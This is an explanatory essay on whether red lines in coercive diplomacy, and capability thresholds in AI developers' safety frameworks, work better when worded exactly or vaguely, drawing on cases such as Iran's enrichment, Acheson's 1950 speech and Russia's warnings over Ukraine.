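# Exact versus vague red lines in coercive diplomacy and AI capability thresholds

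## What a red line consists of, and why its wording is a dilemma

A red line is a limit that one party declares on another's conduct, or on its own, together with a stated or implied response to any crossing. Governments draw red lines against invasions, nuclear programs and chemical weapons. Since 2023, a number of AI companies have published policies that set similar limits on themselves, describing the capabilities at which a model would need stronger safeguards or its developer would have to halt. Both governments and companies must choose how exact to make the wording, and exact and vague wording fail in different ways.

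The same dilemma arises in traffic law. If the speed limit is exactly 50, many drivers go 50 even on a wet night, because it is legal. If the law instead says to "drive safely", drivers have no exact limit to drive up to, but the rule is harder to enforce. Each stop can lead to an argument about what was safe on that road in that weather, and an officer who might lose that argument in court has a reason to let the driver go.

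Montana has tried both vague and exact speed limits. Until December 1998 the state had no numerical daytime limit for cars, and motorists had only to drive at a speed that was "reasonable and proper" for conditions such as the traffic, the weather and the state of their brakes, as Deseret News' *Montana's Speed Law Too Vague, Court Says* (1998) reported. A driver named Stanko, who covered some 50,000 miles a year and testified that he had never had an accident, challenged the rule before the Montana Supreme Court (1998). He argued that it didn't give ordinary motorists fair notice of the speed at which the offense began, and that it left police, judges and juries to decide a question of public policy case by case. The court struck the rule down as unconstitutionally vague, and the state then set a top limit of 75 miles an hour. The writer Walter Kirn, in an essay that Reason's *I Can't Drive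 65* quotes, recalled driving more attentively than ever under the vague rule and then treating 75 as "a new minimum" in any weather. One man's recollection is weak evidence about a state's drivers, but it illustrates well how an exact limit can become a target. The Montana Code Annotated (2003) combines the two approaches by setting fixed maximum speeds and requiring drivers to go slower when conditions call for it.

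### Trigger and response

A red line has two parts, and the problem of wording arises separately in each. The trigger specifies which act or capability counts as a crossing, and the response is what follows a crossing. A trigger is exact if it leaves little room for dispute over whether someone has crossed the line. The British government's science department has recommended a test of this kind for AI, under which "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a developer had reached the threshold (quoted in Pistillo, 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*). The same test would work for any red line.

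A red line's trigger and response can each be exact or vague, which gives four combinations. Suppose one country is worried about a neighbor's army and wants to issue a warning.

| | Exact response | Vague response |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact trigger** | "If more than 5,000 of your soldiers stand within 20 kilometers of the border, we will close it to your trade the next morning." | "If more than 5,000 of your soldiers stand within 20 kilometers of the border, we will respond, and we rule nothing out." |
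| **Vague trigger** | "If your build-up becomes threatening, we will close the border to your trade the next morning." | "If your build-up becomes threatening, we will respond, and we rule nothing out." |

When the trigger and the response are both exact, the neighbor can station 4,900 soldiers at the border without consequence, or it can decide that the position is worth more than the trade and accept the closure. If only the trigger is exact, the neighbor can still safely station 4,900 soldiers, but it doesn't know what would happen if it added 101 more. If only the response is exact, it knows what the response would be but not how many soldiers would trigger it. The country that issued the warning then also has a motive to find that the build-up is not yet threatening, because it has committed itself to one costly measure.

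The remaining combination, vague in both parts, is common. In *A Redline for Iran?*, Brewer and Miller recall that Robert Malley, then the American envoy for Iran, warned that the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran's nuclear advances came "too close for comfort". Neither phrase commits the United States to much, and that freedom is part of the appeal of a vague warning. Guzansky (2013) observes in *Thin Red Lines* that a clear red line constrains the side that draws it as well as the enemy.

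Exactness is a matter of degree. Robinson, Diehl and Pack argue in *Crossing the Red Line* that red lines clearly divide compliance from noncompliance, but actual red lines do this less often than ideal ones. The United States and Israel have in effect warned Iran that building nuclear weapons, or accumulating too much uranium, would mean war, and *Iran*, a briefing paper from the London defense institute RUSI, found areas of ambiguity even in those supposedly clear threats. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that nearly all commitments are ambiguous in their details, many because nobody can define them completely. For example, even a state firmly committed to defending its border does not go to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across it.

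That allows gaming, or keeping to the letter of a limit while defeating its purpose. Schelling gives the example of a child whose parents have said not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet submerged, then stands up, then wades, and no single step is large enough to punish. Schelling called these "salami tactics", after the habit of taking a sausage slice by slice. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) builds its account of international crises around a challenger who tries to make gains by fait accompli, taking something outright and leaving the other side to accept the loss or fight to undo it. Such a challenger can work out from a red line's wording what it can take without crossing the line.

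### Deterrence, compellence and credibility

Coercive diplomacy is the use of threats to change what another state does without full-scale war. Some writers use the term only for threats meant to force a change, but Robinson and colleagues also apply it to threats meant to prevent one, and red lines serve both purposes.

Deterrence means using a threat to keep an opponent from starting something. The deterring side makes its preparations and waits, indefinitely if necessary, leaving the next move to the opponent.

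Compellence, a term coined by Schelling, is the use of a threat to make the other side do something, such as stop or reverse an act already under way. One example is Turkey's 1998 demand that Syria expel the PKK, a Kurdish armed group. A compellent threat needs a deadline, because without one the target can put off compliance indefinitely.

Credibility is how likely the other side thinks the response is if it crosses the line. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, stresses that credibility varies with what is at stake, and that a strong state may lack it where the weaker one cares more. Robinson and colleagues point out that a target may also discount a threat if carrying it out would violate international law, as many military responses to a crossing would.

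Wording affects deterrence and compellence differently. In Schelling's example, "Stop where you are" is simple, whereas "Go back" raises the question of how far. Biddle concludes that precision can matter greatly in compellence, and that some vagueness is occasionally useful for deterrence. Compellence is also the harder of the two. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, whose review of five empirical studies put its success rate at about 35 percent. A comparable figure for deterrence is hard to produce, because an attack that never comes may never have been planned. This also makes the effect of wording hard to judge, since historians can see when a red line was crossed but may find no trace of one that worked.

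A threat also contains a promise. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener believes that standing still is safe, and Schelling insists that this assurance must be as credible as the threat. This largely explains why exact lines invite gaming. An exact trigger assures the target that everything short of the line is safe, which makes compliance worthwhile but also lets the neighbor in the example post 4,900 soldiers at the border without worrying. A vague trigger withdraws some of that assurance, so a cautious target may keep further back, but a target that cannot tell what would satisfy the other side has less reason to try.

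### Vague, misplaced or impossible to check

Critics who call a red line badly drawn may mean different faults, and fixing one can leave the others in place. In the example of the neighbor's army, "a threatening build-up" is a vague trigger, because two honest observers can study the same photographs and disagree. "Any battalion that crosses the border" is exact but comes too late, since the invasion has already begun. "Any signed order to invade" is exact and comes early enough, but the order is secret, so the threatened country can't check whether it has been signed.

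*The Thin Red Line* (Tandler 2012) noted considerable speculation in early 2012 about what the Obama administration's red lines for Iran were. Greater precision would not have settled where to put them. Robinson and colleagues explain that the choice is difficult because most steps toward a bomb have a civilian explanation until very late, when a state begins, for instance, to make plutonium metal. A line at that stage is easy to defend but may come too late to prevent anything, while an earlier line, such as the production of large quantities of highly enriched uranium, may catch a state that is not seeking a weapon.

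Hymans and Gratias contrast President Obama's line, no Iranian nuclear weapon, with Israeli Prime Minister Netanyahu's, no Iranian nuclear weapons capability. They read Netanyahu's position as tacitly assuming that a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, is as good as a bomb. Whether or not that assumption holds, the quantity is attractive as a trigger because inspectors can weigh uranium. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, thinks this preference for tangible indicators causes confusion in dealing with suspect nuclear programs, because it draws attention away from what the other government is trying to achieve. Each candidate line also leaves a different gap for a determined state to exploit, and Altman and Miller found almost nothing on this tradeoff in the academic literature.

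A red line against producing chemical weapons, for example, is hard to check. Most of the work of producing them is making the chemicals, many of which also have industrial uses, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets states make most of these chemicals for peaceful purposes. Whether a state is violating a ban on making them for weapons therefore depends on its purpose, which outsiders cannot readily observe. Robinson and colleagues suggest that this may be why red lines for chemical weapons mostly concern their use.

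### Lines that AI developers draw for themselves

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities require which safeguards, or a halt. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote the early ones, and sixteen companies committed to adopting such frameworks at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Pistillo divides a framework into two parts. The company describes in advance the conditions under which continuing to develop or release a system could be too dangerous without further protection. It then commits to adding that protection if the conditions arise, or to stopping if the protection looks insufficient.

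The conditions are usually capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a safety framework or law calls for safeguards or a halt. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body of leading developers, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

A safety framework also contains a trigger and a response, so it can have the faults described above. Pistillo reports a complaint that OpenAI's 2023 framework was vague because reasonable people could differ over what "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons meant. A developer could instead set an exact trigger based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to produce a model, but that trigger could be in the wrong place. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that compute is relatively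 easy to measure but warns that a smaller model may have harmful abilities while a larger one has only harmless ones.

The analogy with diplomacy is weaker when it comes to who draws the line and who bears the consequences. A government draws a red line for a foreign state, which takes the punishment for crossing it, although the punishing government usually bears some of the harm too. An AI developer draws the line for itself and, under a voluntary framework, also judges whether its own model has crossed it. The developer then bears the burden of the response, which means paying for safeguards, accepting months of delay, and perhaps holding back a product while competitors sell theirs. This response is a precaution rather than a penalty, and the Frontier Model Forum argues for setting thresholds early partly because safeguards against severe harms may take a long time to prepare.

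Under this arrangement, a company can examine its own model far more closely than an intelligence service can examine a foreign army, but it has worse incentives than a state does. Between states, one side is tempted to game an exact line and the other to hide behind a vague one, and each has a reason to expose the other. A developer under a voluntary framework has both temptations. It benefits from stopping just short of an exact threshold and from reading a vague one generously, and outsiders often lack the evidence to contradict it. The Frontier Model Forum itself lists how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold as an open question.

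### The positions in dispute

Advocates of an exact line accept that some actors will go right up to the limit even when that is dangerous. They want a limit so clear that the other side cannot misread it and the party that drew it cannot explain away a crossing. Advocates of a vague line want the other side to stay well back because it doesn't know where the limit is. A middle position states the limit exactly but leaves the response open, in the hope of making the demand clear without committing to a specific penalty.

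Advocates of exact and vague red lines disagree on four questions. The first is whether the vague wording of President Obama's 2012 red line on chemical weapons encouraged the Syrian attacks that followed, or whether the Syrian government would have attacked under any wording. The second is who decides whether a model has crossed a vague threshold, such as the one OpenAI calls Critical, when the developer holds most of the evidence. The third is how much room an exact measure leaves for a company to stay under the limit and still build what the limit was meant to prevent. The fourth is whether states can agree on an exact line at all, when each has reason to prefer wording that binds its rivals more tightly than itself.

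## The case for an exact line

Advocates of exact red lines first point to the risk of misunderstanding. Governments in a crisis often can't talk frankly, and each has reason to doubt what the other tells it. A red line helps them only if both have the same understanding of where it is.

### Stopping points that both sides can see

Schelling studied how people reach this kind of agreement without talking. He asked a group in New Haven, Connecticut, where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had not agreed on a place or time and could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The booth stands out as a meeting place only because each person expects the other to think of it.

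In his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling argued that limits in war work in a similar way. Two enemies can keep to "no gas" without ever negotiating it, whereas "some gas" would require them to settle how much, where and against whom. Rivers, borders and the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons also make conspicuous stopping points.

A line can be exact without being conspicuous. "No more than 5,000 soldiers" is as exact as "no soldiers", but there is no obvious difference between 5,000 and 5,200, and a neighbor that stations the extra 200 can reasonably hope that nobody will start a war over them. A single soldier is harder to overlook when none are allowed. On this view, the strongest lines are both exact and conspicuous, because a state that crosses one knows that everyone else will recognize the violation.

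Land borders provide some evidence. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Persistent Problems with the Gray Zone and an Old Way Forward* (2019) contrasts Korea's Demilitarized Zone with Doklam, where the borders of China, India and Bhutan meet. The Korean zone is a bright line and ill-suited to salami tactics. At Doklam the parties disagree about where the borders meet, and small transgressions are common along that part of China's frontier. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clarity, since the Korean zone is also the most heavily guarded border in the world. The paper adds that states have almost always managed the transgressions on China's frontier peacefully.

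Altman has broader data, covering every case since 1918 in which a state seized territory by fait accompli. Two-thirds of these land grabs targeted a gray area, either an ambiguous stretch of border or an island lying awkwardly between two countries. He argues that a state can seize a gray area with less risk of provoking war. However, states also tend to leave a border ambiguous where they already disagree about who owns the land, so some of these seizures might have happened even if the border had been clear.

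Exact lines are also easier to monitor and harder to cross by mistake. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited the country to 130 metric tons of heavy water, a material used in reactors that can produce plutonium for bombs. Twice in 2016, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran over the limit by less than a ton. Nobody could dispute the figure, and Iran shipped the excess abroad. If the agreement had allowed only "reasonable" quantities, the same excess could have set off a long argument, or Iran could have accumulated much more before anyone objected.

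### Leaders who would pay for backing down

A second argument is that an exact line can help a government carry out its own threat. A government may sincerely threaten to respond and then, once the other side has crossed the line, decide that responding would do it more harm than good. A clear public threat can make backing down less attractive, because the leader may lose support at home. Political scientists call this loss an audience cost.

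Suppose that ignoring a crossing would do a government 4 units of harm and punishing it would do 6. The government will ignore the crossing, and an opponent who knows these figures will go ahead. If the leader has threatened punishment on television, however, and voters would punish a retreat, that adds 3 units to the harm of ignoring the crossing. The total is now 7, against 6 for punishing it, so the threat becomes believable. Exact wording matters because voters can punish a retreat only if they can tell that there has been one. After a vague threat, the leader can say that the other side never crossed the line.

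James Fearon, in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), gave this idea its standard form. He modeled a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. The audience cost of backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on, which gives a leader who is bluffing more reason to back down early. A leader who stays in therefore reveals something about how far the country is willing to go, which helps the other side judge whether to settle.

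In a passage reproduced in the Isegoria blog post *Nations have been known to bluff*, Schelling observes that a government obliged to appear responsible can hardly seem impetuous about its most important decisions, so it has to make its threats believable in some other way. His example is President Kennedy's address to the country on October 22, 1962, at the start of the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy declared that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any nation in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack requiring full retaliation. He left little doubt about either the trigger or the response.

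The evidence for audience costs is mixed. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) estimated their effects statistically and found that, once a dispute has begun, they encourage a country to stand firm and put pressure on its opponent to back down. It also found that countries with higher audience costs start more disputes because they can expect to do well in them, so making threats believable may also lead to more threats.

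Political scientists who studied crises since 1945 found hardly any leaders bound in this way. Leaders mostly avoided threats that would commit them unambiguously, voters cared more about the substance of a policy than about whether it matched the leader's words, and authoritarian opponents did not seem to interpret democratic politics as the theory assumes. Leaders' reluctance to commit themselves is a particular problem for advocates of exact lines, because it means the mechanism may seldom operate even if it is sound.

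### The lawyers' version

Lawyers have long argued about a similar choice, between rules and standards. A rule is a law whose content the legislature settles before people act, such as a speed limit of 50. A standard, such as "drive safely", gets its content afterward, when a court decides whether a particular driver met it. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared their economic costs. A rule takes more work to write, because someone has to decide in advance what conduct is right, while a standard takes more work to use, because every driver, police officer and judge has to work that out again.

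How often people will use the law therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 10 to write and 4 each time. After 30 uses both have cost 130, and from then on the rule is cheaper. At these costs, a rule would soon be cheaper for traffic laws, which people apply more than 30 times in a single morning.

On Kaplow's reasoning, the lines most worth making exact are those that many people must apply again and again. A red line against invasion can meet this description even if it is never tested, because a neighboring country consults the line whenever it moves a battalion, and intelligence analysts consult it as they watch the border. Similarly, inspectors apply a limit on a nuclear program at every inspection.

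An exact rule can be complex. Kaplow's encyclopedia entry *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) treats the precision of a law and the choice between rules and standards as separate problems. A single speed limit prohibits some safe driving on dry roads and permits some dangerous driving on ice. A legislature could instead set one limit for dry roads and another for ice, and both would still be rules. Some of the crudeness that critics blame on exact lines comes from using one number where several would fit better.

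A rule also leaves less to argue over afterward. A factory owner usually knows better than the regulator what compliance would cost. Under a standard, the owner can use that knowledge to influence what the regulator later considers reasonable. Once a rule has fixed the requirement, the owner has much less to gain by doing so.

### How nuclear programs get around red lines

The main objection is that an opponent facing an exact line knows how much it can get away with. Altman and Miller developed this point in a 2017 theory of how states challenge the red lines that others draw around their nuclear programs. They argue that a red line can be exploited if it is arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable. Each weakness comes in degrees and has examples in the history of nuclear weapons.

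Nothing makes the position of an arbitrary line conspicuous. In September 1984 President Reagan asked Pakistan's ruler, Zia ul-Haq, not to enrich uranium beyond 5 percent. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and no natural boundary separates 5 percent from 6. Within about two years American officials had evidence that Pakistan had gone well past the limit, yet U.S. aid continued until 1990. The choice of number was probably not the main reason aid continued, since the United States needed Pakistan's help in arming the Afghans fighting the Soviet army.

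Israel exploited an imprecise line. It had promised not to be the first country to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East, and in November 1968, during talks on the sale of American Phantom jets, the Pentagon official Paul Warnke tried to find out what Israel meant by the word. Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's ambassador, suggested that a country had not introduced a weapon that it had neither tested nor announced. Warnke thought that having the weapon was enough, but the United States sold the jets anyway.

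A red line that covers only one route to a nuclear bomb leaves another open. In the 1970s the United States worked to stop Pakistan from buying a French plant for separating plutonium, and France withdrew from the sale in 1978. Meanwhile, Pakistan was building a plant at Kahuta to enrich uranium, which can also fuel a bomb.

Iraq showed what can happen when outsiders cannot check whether a state is obeying a limit. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbade it to build nuclear weapons, and it accepted inspections at the sites it declared. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded a secret enrichment program elsewhere. Foreign governments learned how large that program was only after the 1991 Gulf War.

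Exact wording removes imprecision but does not by itself fix the other three weaknesses. It can make them worse if a government chooses an arbitrary number because it is exact, or guards only the one activity that inspectors can count. But a state may cross a weak line for reasons unrelated to the weakness, as the Pakistani enrichment case suggests.

### Iran and the 20 percent line

On September 27, 2012, Netanyahu held up a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line on it, Robinson and colleagues recount. The line meant that Iran must not complete the second stage of enrichment, which raised uranium to about 20 percent.

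A country with enough uranium enriched to 20 percent has done most of the work of making bomb fuel. Out of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Removing 965 of the others leaves 7 in 35, or 20 percent. Removing just 27 more leaves 7 in 8, close to the 90 percent that weapons usually require. Real centrifuges also lose some uranium-235, but most of the work still comes before the 20 percent stage.

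Netanyahu did not give a weight, but analysts took "enough" to mean about 240 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. That much gas contains roughly 160 kilograms of uranium, a fifth of which, about 32 kilograms, is uranium-235. The IAEA sets the "significant quantity" for a bomb at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, so 32 kilograms allows for some losses in the final stage. The IAEA's reports over the next year showed how Iran stayed below 240 kilograms of the gas.

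| IAEA report | 20 percent gas produced since 2010 | Still held as gas |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 189 kg | 91 kg |
| February 2013 | 280 kg | 167 kg |
| November 2013 | 410 kg | 196 kg |

If Iran had kept all its 20 percent uranium as gas, it would have passed 240 kilograms around the end of 2012. Instead it turned about half into uranium oxide, a powder used to make reactor fuel. It also increased its installed centrifuges from about 11,500 in August 2012 to about 19,000 in November 2013. The added centrifuges meant Iran could enrich faster from any starting point, including its much larger stock of uranium below 5 percent, so a cap on the 20 percent gas protected Israel less as Iran installed more of them.

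The line arguably held, since Iran's stock stayed under 240 kilograms, and in November 2013 Iran agreed to stop enriching to 20 percent and to dispose of the gas it had, which it did by the following July. Iran could also be said to have gamed the line, because it kept to the letter of the limit while shortening its path to a bomb, and it could have turned the oxide back into gas with some delay. There is some doubt about both accounts because Iran had already converted about half of its 20 percent gas a month before Netanyahu spoke, as the first row of the table shows, so it had a reason to convert gas before there was a line to avoid. Netanyahu's warning may have encouraged Iran to continue, but sanctions and the election of a new Iranian president in 2013 were also pushing it toward a deal.

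The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran capped enrichment at 3.67 percent and the stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms. The United States withdrew in 2018, and in 2021 Iran resumed enriching to 20 percent and then reached 60 percent. Brewer and Miller estimated in December 2021 that Iran could produce enough material for a bomb in perhaps a month. Building a weapon that a missile could carry would probably take another year or two, but inspectors did not track that work, which helps explain why governments keep drawing their lines at enrichment.

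By May 2022 Iran held gas containing about 238 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent, more than the roughly 160 kilograms implied by Netanyahu's line. Netanyahu was out of office, and Israel did not bomb Iran. In August 2024 *Blocking the Breakout* (Noronha 2024), a paper from a pro-Israel defense institute in Washington, still urged American policymakers to work out how to identify, declare and enforce a red line.

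Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. By then Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. In November 2025 the IAEA reported that it still could not verify what had happened to that stock. Whatever prompted the attack, it came three years after Iran had passed the amount in the 2012 warning.

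### What an exact line seems to permit

A second drawback of an exact line is that it seems to permit everything outside it. Lebovic pairs red lines with "green lights", the activities that a government says a suspect nuclear program may pursue. A government can also give a green light unintentionally, by leaving something off a list of what it will defend.

The usual example is US Secretary of State Dean Acheson's speech at the National Press Club in Washington on January 12, 1950. Acheson described a "defensive perimeter" in the Pacific that ran from the Aleutian Islands through Japan and the Ryukyu Islands to the Philippines. South Korea lay outside it. North Korea invaded in June, and critics have said ever since that Acheson invited the attack. Within days, President Truman sent American forces to defend South Korea.

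The record gives this reading only limited support. Acheson said that places beyond the perimeter, if attacked, would have to rely first on their own resistance and then on the commitments other countries had made under the United Nations Charter. He did not say that the United States would abandon them. General Douglas MacArthur had already publicly described a similar line in March 1949, and the last American combat troops had left Korea that June.

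Soviet documents that became available in the 1990s show that the North Korean leader, Kim Il-sung, had been asking Stalin to back an invasion since 1949. Stalin refused that year, signaled a change of mind on January 30, 1950, less than three weeks after Acheson's speech, and gave his approval in April. Historians who have studied the documents find little sign that the speech influenced the decision much, though the timing still raises the suspicion that it did. Since Kim first asked, the Soviet Union had also tested an atomic bomb, the Communists had won the civil war in China, and Stalin had begun negotiating an alliance with them. Stalin did think the United States was unlikely to intervene, but he could have concluded that from the withdrawal of its troops alone.

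Even if this example is weak, publishing an exact list of what a government will fight for is dangerous unless the government is sure the list is complete. The Truman administration did not know it would fight for South Korea until after North Korea invaded.

### Margins, more lines and redrawn lines

Defenders of exact lines answer that most of these problems come from drawing a line carelessly, and they propose several remedies.

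If an opponent will go right up to the limit, a government can add a safety margin by setting the limit well short of the danger. Iran was making about 15 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent each month in 2012 and 2013, so a government that relied on quarterly reports could have figures that were 45 kilograms out of date. To be sure of stopping Iran before 240 kilograms, it would have needed a line at 195, which Iran's stock in November 2013 would just have crossed. But a margin makes the threat less believable, because everyone can see that 195 kilograms is not enough for a bomb, and few governments would go to war over it.

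Another remedy is to draw several lines, so that an opponent who stops short of one runs into the next. The 2015 agreement limited the level of enrichment, the size of the stock and the number of centrifuges, which blocked the way Iran had got around Netanyahu's line. This deals with incompleteness better than any single number could. But it also creates more chances for small violations, such as the excess heavy water of 2016, and a state that overlooks many of them may teach its opponent that the limits are loosely enforced.

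In slides published by the research company NSI (2018), Altman himself calls a clear declaratory policy "no panacea." He also recommends tripwires, which are small forces stationed where an attacker would have to fight them, and cites the Western garrisons in West Berlin during the Cold War as a precedent. A tripwire makes a line conspicuous on the ground and a crossing hard to ignore, but stationing the troops can itself provoke the other side.

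The last remedy is to redraw a line after someone finds a way around it, as legislatures do with tax law and as the United States has done with its limits on chip exports. A regulator can do this because the people it regulates must obey the new rule too, but a state has no such authority over a rival. *When Redlines Fail* (Altman and Powers 2022), written as Russian troops massed near Ukraine, argues that "abandoning redlines altogether is not the answer", but also that an adversary can ignore them. It also matters whether the new line is stricter or looser than the old one. Before 2012, Israel had drawn a series of lines against earlier stages of Iran's nuclear program, and Iran had passed them. Each new line allowed what the previous one had forbidden, which gave Iran little reason to think that the latest would be the last.

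## The case for a vague line

When Israel gave up one of its public lines on Iran's nuclear program and drew another, everyone could see it. A government that keeps its line vague avoids that embarrassment. A vague line also gives the opponent no figure, such as 240 kilograms, to stay under, which is why Guzansky sees some advantage in leaving a line partly vague.

### Caution, room to maneuver and saving face

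A vague warning discourages small moves without promising a response to each of them. If the country worried about its neighbor's army warns only against a "threatening" build-up, a cautious neighbor will keep to a number of soldiers that nobody could call threatening. An exact limit of 1,000 soldiers might leave the same margin of safety, but a threat to enforce any limit set that far below the dangerous level would be hard to believe.

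A vague line also doesn't openly permit anything. Brown, in The Hill's *Guidelines for laying down red lines*, worried that President Obama's warning about chemical weapons would suggest to Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, that he could go on killing his opponents by other means. French President Emmanuel Macron took a similar view in early 2024, after raising the possibility of sending troops to Ukraine. He said that one should never reveal one's red lines to an opponent who habitually crosses lines, according to Eurointelligence's *The limits of strategic ambiguity* (2024).

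Vague wording also leaves the government that drew the line free to decide later what to do. Guzansky points out that a detailed red line gives the opponent control over when a crisis reaches its decisive point. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), nuclear threats are so often ambiguous partly because the leaders who make them may not know what they intend to do. An exact line would then commit the country to something that nobody has decided. Other governments may keep their lines vague as a matter of policy. Pacific Forum's *Blurred lines, sharp tools* argues that China limits other states' choices by making them guess where its lines are, and that reacting to only some crossings lets it deny that it ever had a fixed line.

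Both sides may also need a way to retreat without humiliation. Suppose the neighbor has 6,000 soldiers at the border and the stated limit is 5,000. If it withdraws 1,000, it visibly obeys a foreign threat. Under a vague warning, it can send 3,000 home and announce the end of an exercise. The country that issued the warning can retreat too, because it hasn't risked the audience costs that follow a broken public commitment. Brown recommends keeping any warning broad enough for the other side to back down without great loss of face, and loose enough to leave time for diplomacy.

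Brown's model is President Eisenhower. In December 1954 the United States signed a treaty to defend Taiwan, the nearby Pescadores islands, and any other territories the two governments might later agree on. The treaty left open whether the United States would fight for the small islands that Taiwan's government still held just off the Chinese coast. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called the policy "deterrence by uncertainty". China never invaded Taiwan or the main offshore islands, Quemoy and Matsu, but its troops seized a smaller one, Yijiangshan, in January 1955, and Taiwan's forces abandoned the nearby Dachen islands the next month. China lacked the ships to invade Taiwan, so it might have held back whatever the treaty said.

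A government can get some of these benefits from an exact line if it delivers the message privately. Knight, in *Of Nuclear Bluffs and Red Lines in the Ukraine War*, considers the difference between public and private red lines crucial, and thinks Obama should have sent his warning to Syria through diplomats. Guzansky describes an apparent success from January 2012, when the United States reportedly sent Iran's supreme leader a secret message that disrupting shipping in the Strait of Hormuz would cross a red line. Iran had threatened to close the strait, but it stayed open. However, the US Navy had also warned Iran publicly, and closing the strait would have stopped much of Iran's own oil trade. A drawback of private threats is that voters who never heard them can't punish a leader for abandoning them.

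### A worked example

A small model with illustrative numbers shows when vagueness restrains a challenger and when it backfires. The challenger chooses how far to go, from 0 to 100, and gains that many points. If it goes past the line, the other side punishes it with probability *q*, and a punished challenger loses 150 points. The challenger makes the choice that gives it the most points on average.

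Suppose first that everyone knows the line is at 20. The challenger can stop there and keep 20 points for certain. If it crosses at all, it may as well go to 100, because the punishment is no worse. Going to 100 is worth 100 − 150*q* on average, so stopping is better when *q* is above 80/150, or about 0.53.

Now suppose the line is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40. If the challenger goes to 10, it has a one-in-four chance of crossing the line. With *q* at 0.8, it gains 10 points but loses an average of 30 (a quarter of 0.8 × 150). Going to 20 doubles both the gain and the loss. Going to any level *x* within the range is worth *x* − 150*q* × *x*/40, which is negative whenever *q* is above about 0.27. The challenger should then either stay at 0 or ignore the line and go to 100. It stays at 0 if *q* is above 100/150, or about 0.67.

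A less vague line might be anywhere from 10 to 30. The challenger can then go to 10 without risk, and it stops there if 10 is more than 100 − 150*q*, that is, if *q* is above 0.60.

| Where the line is | Value of *q* needed | Challenger's choice at *q* = 0.8 | Challenger's choice at *q* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be at 20 | above 0.53 | 20 | 20 |
| Anywhere from 10 to 30 | above 0.60 | 10 | 10 or 100, equally good |
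| Anywhere from 0 to 40 | above 0.67 | 0 | 100 |

At *q* = 0.8 all three lines hold, and the vaguest restrains the challenger most. But vagueness may lower *q*, because it gives the side that drew the line an excuse not to punish. If *q* stays at 0.8 under the exact line but falls to 0.6 under the vaguest, the exact line still stops the challenger at 20. The vaguest fails completely, because the challenger now expects 10 points from going all the way and none from holding back.

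The threat behind a vague line has to be more believable because the target gets less in return for restraint. This is Schelling's point about assurance, expressed in numbers.

The model sets the same punishment for a crossing at 21 as for one at 100, although a government would probably punish the smaller crossing less. It also assumes that the challenger knows the exact odds, which no real opponent does. An opponent that doesn't know the odds may plan for the worst, and *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* applies that idea to Taiwan. In its model, ambiguity leads China to act as if the United States would defend the island and Taiwan to act as if it would not, so China holds back and Taiwan keeps up its own defenses. However, that ambiguity is about whether the United States would respond, rather than which Chinese act would trigger a response.

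The model's most important omission is probing. Its challenger moves once, but a real one can take a small step, wait to see what happens, and take another. With *q* at 0.8 and the line anywhere from 0 to 40, a first step from 0 to 1 has a 1-in-40 chance of crossing. If any crossing could bring the full punishment, the expected punishment for that step would be 3 points, more than the 1 point gained, so the challenger would stay where it was.

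But few governments would impose the full punishment for so small a step. Suppose the first step across the line brings only a sharp protest, and the challenger loses 10 points but can then step back. On average, it loses 0.25 points by taking the first step. Later steps are riskier, because less of the range remains, but the challenger still gains more than it loses on average until it is close to 30. A challenger that would have stayed at 0 can move most of the way up the range in small steps, or learn from a protest exactly where the line is.

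### Russia's warnings over arms for Ukraine

Russia's warnings to Western governments after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022 are a long test of vague red lines against opponents that could probe them. Russia's published doctrine already used vague wording, allowing it to use nuclear weapons against a conventional attack that put the existence of the state in jeopardy. In *Escalation for De-Escalation?* (2019), published by the academic network PONARS Eurasia, the Ukrainian nuclear policy specialist Polina Sinovets argued that Moscow kept such conditions vague on purpose, to make NATO extra cautious and to leave Russia free to interpret a conflict as it liked. "Existence", for instance, might mean the survival of the country or only of its government.

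On the day Russia invaded Ukraine, Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who stood in Russia's way would face consequences never seen in their history. He did not say what would count as standing in the way. Three days later he announced that he was putting Russia's nuclear forces on high alert. According to Sinovets's memo *All Blushes of Autumn* (2023), the alert led to the cancellation of a plan to give Ukraine Polish MiG-29 fighter jets. *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (Stein 2023) recounts that the alert turned out to involve little more than extra staff at command centers. Poland sent some of the jets a year later.

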